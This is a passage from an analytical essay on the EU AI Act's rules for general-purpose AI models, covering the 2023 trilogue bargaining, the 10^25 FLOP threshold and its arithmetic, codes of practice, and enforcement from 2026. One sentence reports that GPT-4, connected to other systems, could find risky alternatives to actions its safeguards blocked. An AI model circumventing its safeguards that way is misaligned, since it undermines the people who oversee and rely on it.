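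Critics could respond that developers had disclosed little when disclosure was optional. A Stanford University study cited by Corporate Europe Observatory compared existing models with Parliament's proposed requirements and found that developers "rarely disclose adequate information" about their data, their computing resources and the deployment of their models. None of those duties was in force, so the finding is a fair indication of what companies publish when they have a choice. The governments' timetable was also slow. The non-paper calls for an observation period of defined length but does not specify it, and an impact assessment and probably new legislation would have to follow before anyone faced a sanction. Developers might release several generations of models in that time. On balance the critics had the stronger argument here, at least for documentation, which a company can produce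 before there is a science of testing models.

### The eve of the trilogue

The Commission first tried to find a compromise. On 19 November, the day after the non-paper, it circulated a text that referred to "general-purpose AI models", according to the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge (2023). Parliament rejected the non-paper, and the shadow rapporteurs cancelled a meeting planned for the Monday. Another technical meeting, on 27 November, ended without progress on foundation models. However, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*, Parliament remained open to a code of conduct and suggested criteria that the EU could update. It still wanted rules in the law itself, which a code could supplement but not replace.

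The presidency's text of 28 November went some way towards both sides. In its note to the ambassadors, the Council of the European Union keeps duties in the law for all models:

- evaluation of the model
- technical documentation, and information for downstream providers
- a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content
- machine-readable marking of AI-made output

A heavier tier would cover models with "systemic risk". The law would presume a model belonged in this tier if its training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations, or if it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The user count, which in October had defined a separate tier for systems, now applied to models. Developers of these models would have to assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

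The concessions to the three governments were easy to miss. The presidency described the obligations as "very limited". They no longer included the outside red-teaming and independent audits from October, and companies only had to document any adversarial testing they had done. Developers could show that they complied by following a code of practice approved by the Commission, or by other adequate means, which might include self-regulation. According to a footnote, model cards would also be mentioned. But the presidency kept the two-tier structure, which the three governments had explicitly rejected.

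The presidency also asked the governments whether they could accept an exemption for open-source models without systemic risk, and whether future codes might cover energy consumption. Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council's revised negotiating mandate* reports that the ambassadors approved a revised mandate on Friday 1 December. The same day, Stanford CRFM (2023), a university centre that studies foundation models, still described the Council as divided, with Spain pushing for two tiers and France, Germany and Italy for self-regulation.

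## The outcome: a compute threshold and codes of practice

The negotiators settled on two tiers in December 2023. The law itself would set duties for every general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, the Act's new name for a foundation model, and additional duties for models with systemic risk. They also lowered the compute threshold from 10^26 operations, in the presidency's text of 28 November, to 10^25, so a model needed only a tenth as much training compute to enter the heavier tier.

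Madiega describes this result in almost the same words in the March and September 2024 editions of his main briefing. Both refer to the bargaining only as "protracted negotiations", so a Member could not have learned from them that other figures had been under discussion. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024), which Madiega cites on another point, reports that negotiators debated thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26, a 100,000-fold range.

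### The rules as Madiega summarizes them

According to Madiega's March 2024 briefing for the European Parliament, all GPAI providers must keep technical documentation up to date and give downstream providers the information they need. They must also adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content. Providers outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Madiega describes this exemption more carefully than in his 2023 texts, adding in an endnote that open-source models must comply if they present systemic risk.

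A provider must notify the Commission if it uses more than 10^25 FLOPs to train a model, and the law then presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The provider has to assess and mitigate the risks continuously, protect the model's cybersecurity, report serious incidents and correct what went wrong. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and would consider factors such as the training data, the model's autonomy and the number of users. The number of users could trigger the presumption in the presidency's November text, but in the final deal it counts only towards designation.

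Madiega does not mention that providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing. He also omits that a provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold can argue that it does not present systemic risks, as Kutterer explains. The threshold is therefore less automatic than it appears in the briefing. Madiega gives watermarking as an example of technology for respecting copyright, which is odd because developers cannot use a watermark on AI output to identify which works their owners have withheld from training.

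### Counting operations

Madiega explains FLOPs as "floating-point operations per second", and an endnote adds that they measure a computer's processing speed. This is wrong, because the Act counts the total number of operations used to train a model, not how many a computer performs each second. He repeated the error in the September edition for the European Parliament.

Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips, each of which performs 400 trillion operations per second. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second and reach the threshold of 10^25 operations in about 29 days. If the threshold were a speed, the company would need 25 billion of these chips to reach it, and nobody would have to notify the Commission. Confusing the total with a speed is a common mistake. Kutterer correctly describes the test as cumulative, but elsewhere in the article writes "FLOP/s", a unit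 of speed, for a total.

The total number of operations needed to train a language model is roughly 6 times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The 6 is there because each token takes about two operations per parameter to process, plus about four to work out how the parameter should change.

- A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the line.
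- A model with 400 billion parameters and the same data needs 3.6 × 10^25, more than three times the threshold.

Real models are close to both examples. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation used to train AI models, estimates the training compute of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 7.9 × 10^24 floating-point operations and that of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B at 3.8 × 10^25.

The developer of the smaller model in the example would exceed the threshold by using about 17 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. It could also stop just short, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. Epoch AI has a method of inferring computation from benchmark scores. When it tested the method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25, above the threshold, though its actual total was below it. The Commission therefore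 depends heavily on companies' own figures. A recital reproduced in *Article 52*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of that part of the Act, gives providers two weeks to notify the Commission once they meet the threshold or know that they will.

### What each side got

Parliament got binding duties for every model, which the three governments had opposed, but these duties required much less than Article 28b. The agreement kept the requirements on documentation and information for downstream providers. It broadened the summary of training content, which Parliament had wanted only from generative models and only for copyrighted material. The duties to reduce risks and ensure cybersecurity applied only to models in the upper tier.

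Philipp Hacker, a law professor who had co-written one of the proposals in Madiega's March 2023 note, called the minimum standards "extremely toothless" in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023), within two days of the deal. He wanted cybersecurity, red-teaming and safeguards against illegal output for all foundation models. Like Parliament, he reasoned that if the developer leaves a fault in a model, a thousand downstream companies may each have to fix it. He cites an estimate by The Future Society that compliance would add only about 1% to development costs, even for models trained with around 10^24 operations. This is a good answer for companies with Mistral's ambitions, but it is less convincing for a small developer with a cheap model, because the fixed costs of compliance are a larger share of the total.

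The structure came from the Spanish presidency's tiers. Kutterer compares it to the Digital Services Act, which puts basic duties on all online platforms and heavier ones on very large platforms. However, negotiators did not restore the compulsory outside red-teaming they had discussed in October, so Parliament ended up with testing that companies could do themselves.

France, Germany and Italy lost on their main point, that the Act should regulate uses of the technology rather than the technology itself. Kutterer argues that the systemic-risk category expands the risk-based approach without departing from it, but the category adds a kind of risk not tied to any particular use. The three governments still got much of what they wanted, because ordinary models have mostly paperwork duties and open-source developers have fewer of them.

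The heavier tier also seemed remote from European companies at the time. In December 2023, Hacker knew of only GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini and one or two other models above the threshold. But the French company Mistral probably reached it before the Act became law. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large, released in February 2024, took 1.1 × 10^25 operations to train, though the estimate is imprecise because Epoch AI derived it from the cost of training.

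### How the two codes differ

The final Act's code of practice is easy to confuse with the code of conduct in the three governments' non-paper.

| | Code of conduct (non-paper) | Code of practice (final Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Takes the place of most statutory duties | Helps a provider show that it meets statutory duties |
| If a company does not follow it | No sanction at first | The company must show compliance in another way |
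| Fines | Possible only after an observation period and an impact assessment | Available since August 2026 for breaches of the Act's duties |

A company that ignores the code of practice must still meet all its duties under the Act. Kutterer calls this co-regulation, and expects a code to keep up with the technology better than formal standards, which take longer to agree. Hacker thought pure self-regulation dangerous, but welcomed the codes as a way to use industry's knowledge and make vague duties specific.

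Codes of practice risk letting companies write their own rules. In March 2024, Madiega reported a warning from academics that the process "risks privileging regulated parties". In September, he dropped that phrase but kept the concern about unrepresentative participants and added one about fundamental rights.

The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises GPAI models, was due to have the code ready within nine months of the Act's entry into force, but it came out in July 2025, about two months late. According to the European Commission, the code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all GPAI providers, while the safety and security chapter is only for the small number with systemic-risk models.

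OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code in the summer of 2025. So did Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the companies most prominent in the French and German case against binding rules. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A year later, the European Commission (2026) said that most providers of the most advanced models had signed the code and were applying it.

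The Commission also published guidelines for GPAI providers in July 2025, which set their own rough compute tests. They treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a GPAI provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. This largely meets a request by Hacker, who wanted companies that only fine-tune a model to be presumed outside the GPAI rules.

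Madiega wrote that the Commission could approve a code through an implementing act, giving it general validity across the EU. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, removed that power. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the Act's duties and publishes its assessment. The reason given in the recitals is that codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption of conformity, so a company that follows one can still be in breach of the law. Madiega had reserved that presumption for harmonised European standards, although his heading, "Codes of practice and presumption of conformity", links it to codes. The regulation also postponed the rules for high-risk systems but did not change the GPAI duties or the threshold.

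### Is 10^25 the right figure?

Madiega briefly reports, citing a 2024 paper, that Hacker thinks the threshold is too high. Hacker had already explained the objection in the December statement. He argued that models trained with around 10^24 operations, such as GPT-3.5 and the Claude and Bard of the time, already showed risks to safety and cybersecurity, but would face only the minimum obligations under a 10^25 threshold. He wanted the Commission to lower the threshold to 10^24, which would bring in the 100-billion-parameter model from the example above.

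Madiega writes in an endnote that the threshold "should be adjusted over time" and that the Commission can designate models that fall below it. The Commission would change the threshold through a delegated act, which is quicker than passing a new law. Under the amended text of the Act, this power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either institution can also block an individual delegated act within three months. The governments that resisted binding rules in 2023 would therefore have another chance to object, but they would need enough allies in the Council.

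The upper tier already contains dozens of models, contrary to Hacker's worry that it would be nearly empty. Epoch AI has identified 33 models at or above 10^25 operations and 22 more that it could not rule out. Its list appears to stop in mid-2025, so the number must be considerably higher by now. The Act obliges the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it current, but no official list is known so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators who use compute thresholds will have to handle many more models or raise the threshold.

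That is the opposite of what Hacker recommended, though his concern about smaller models may still be right. Kutterer points out that small models trained on more and better data can already outperform larger ones, so a fixed threshold will "decay over time". The upper tier will include more models that are no longer exceptional, while increasingly capable ones stay below it. Raising the threshold would reduce the first problem but worsen the second, and lowering it would do the reverse. The Commission's power to designate individual models looks more useful than moving the threshold, provided it has the staff to find the right ones.

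### Which risks count as systemic?

Madiega sums up Kutterer's criticism as a call for a "robust taxonomy" that links classes of risk to what models can do. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to high-impact capabilities, and it defines those capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Kutterer finds this circular. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4, for example, lists disinformation, bias, cyberattacks and weapons among the model's risks, but most of these had already appeared with smaller models. The new risk was that GPT-4, when connected to other systems, could find risky alternatives to things its safeguards blocked. On a strict reading of the Act's definition, disinformation might not count as systemic, even though it could do damage across the EU, because a small model can produce it too.

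The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) has since narrowed the question by giving companies examples of harms to look for: AI that escapes human control, offensive hacking, incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards, manipulation that harms people, and damage to fundamental rights. A taxonomy of the kind Kutterer wanted would also have to state what a model must be able to do before each harm becomes a serious prospect. The code of practice leaves companies to define these capability levels themselves.

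### Enforcement since August 2026

In Madiega's timetable, the provisions on "GPAI and penalties" apply twelve months after the Act enters into force. The duties did start then, on 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. But the Commission could not investigate GPAI providers, order corrections or impose fines until a year later, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). The fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission can also demand access to a model for testing and ask a provider to withdraw it from the market.

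The European Commission intends to begin with technical discussions with providers, which it calls its "first tool of choice", and to keep its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. This partly resembles the gradual approach that the three governments wanted, except that a company that will not cooperate can already face a fine. The Commission has also announced a dedicated channel through which downstream providers can report the developers whose models they use. The channel gives some help to small firms, which Parliament argued in 2023 could not secure what they needed by contract.

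How much the AI Office can do will depend on its size. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for GPAI supervision by 2030. The July 2026 amendments promise the office "adequate resources" but give no number.
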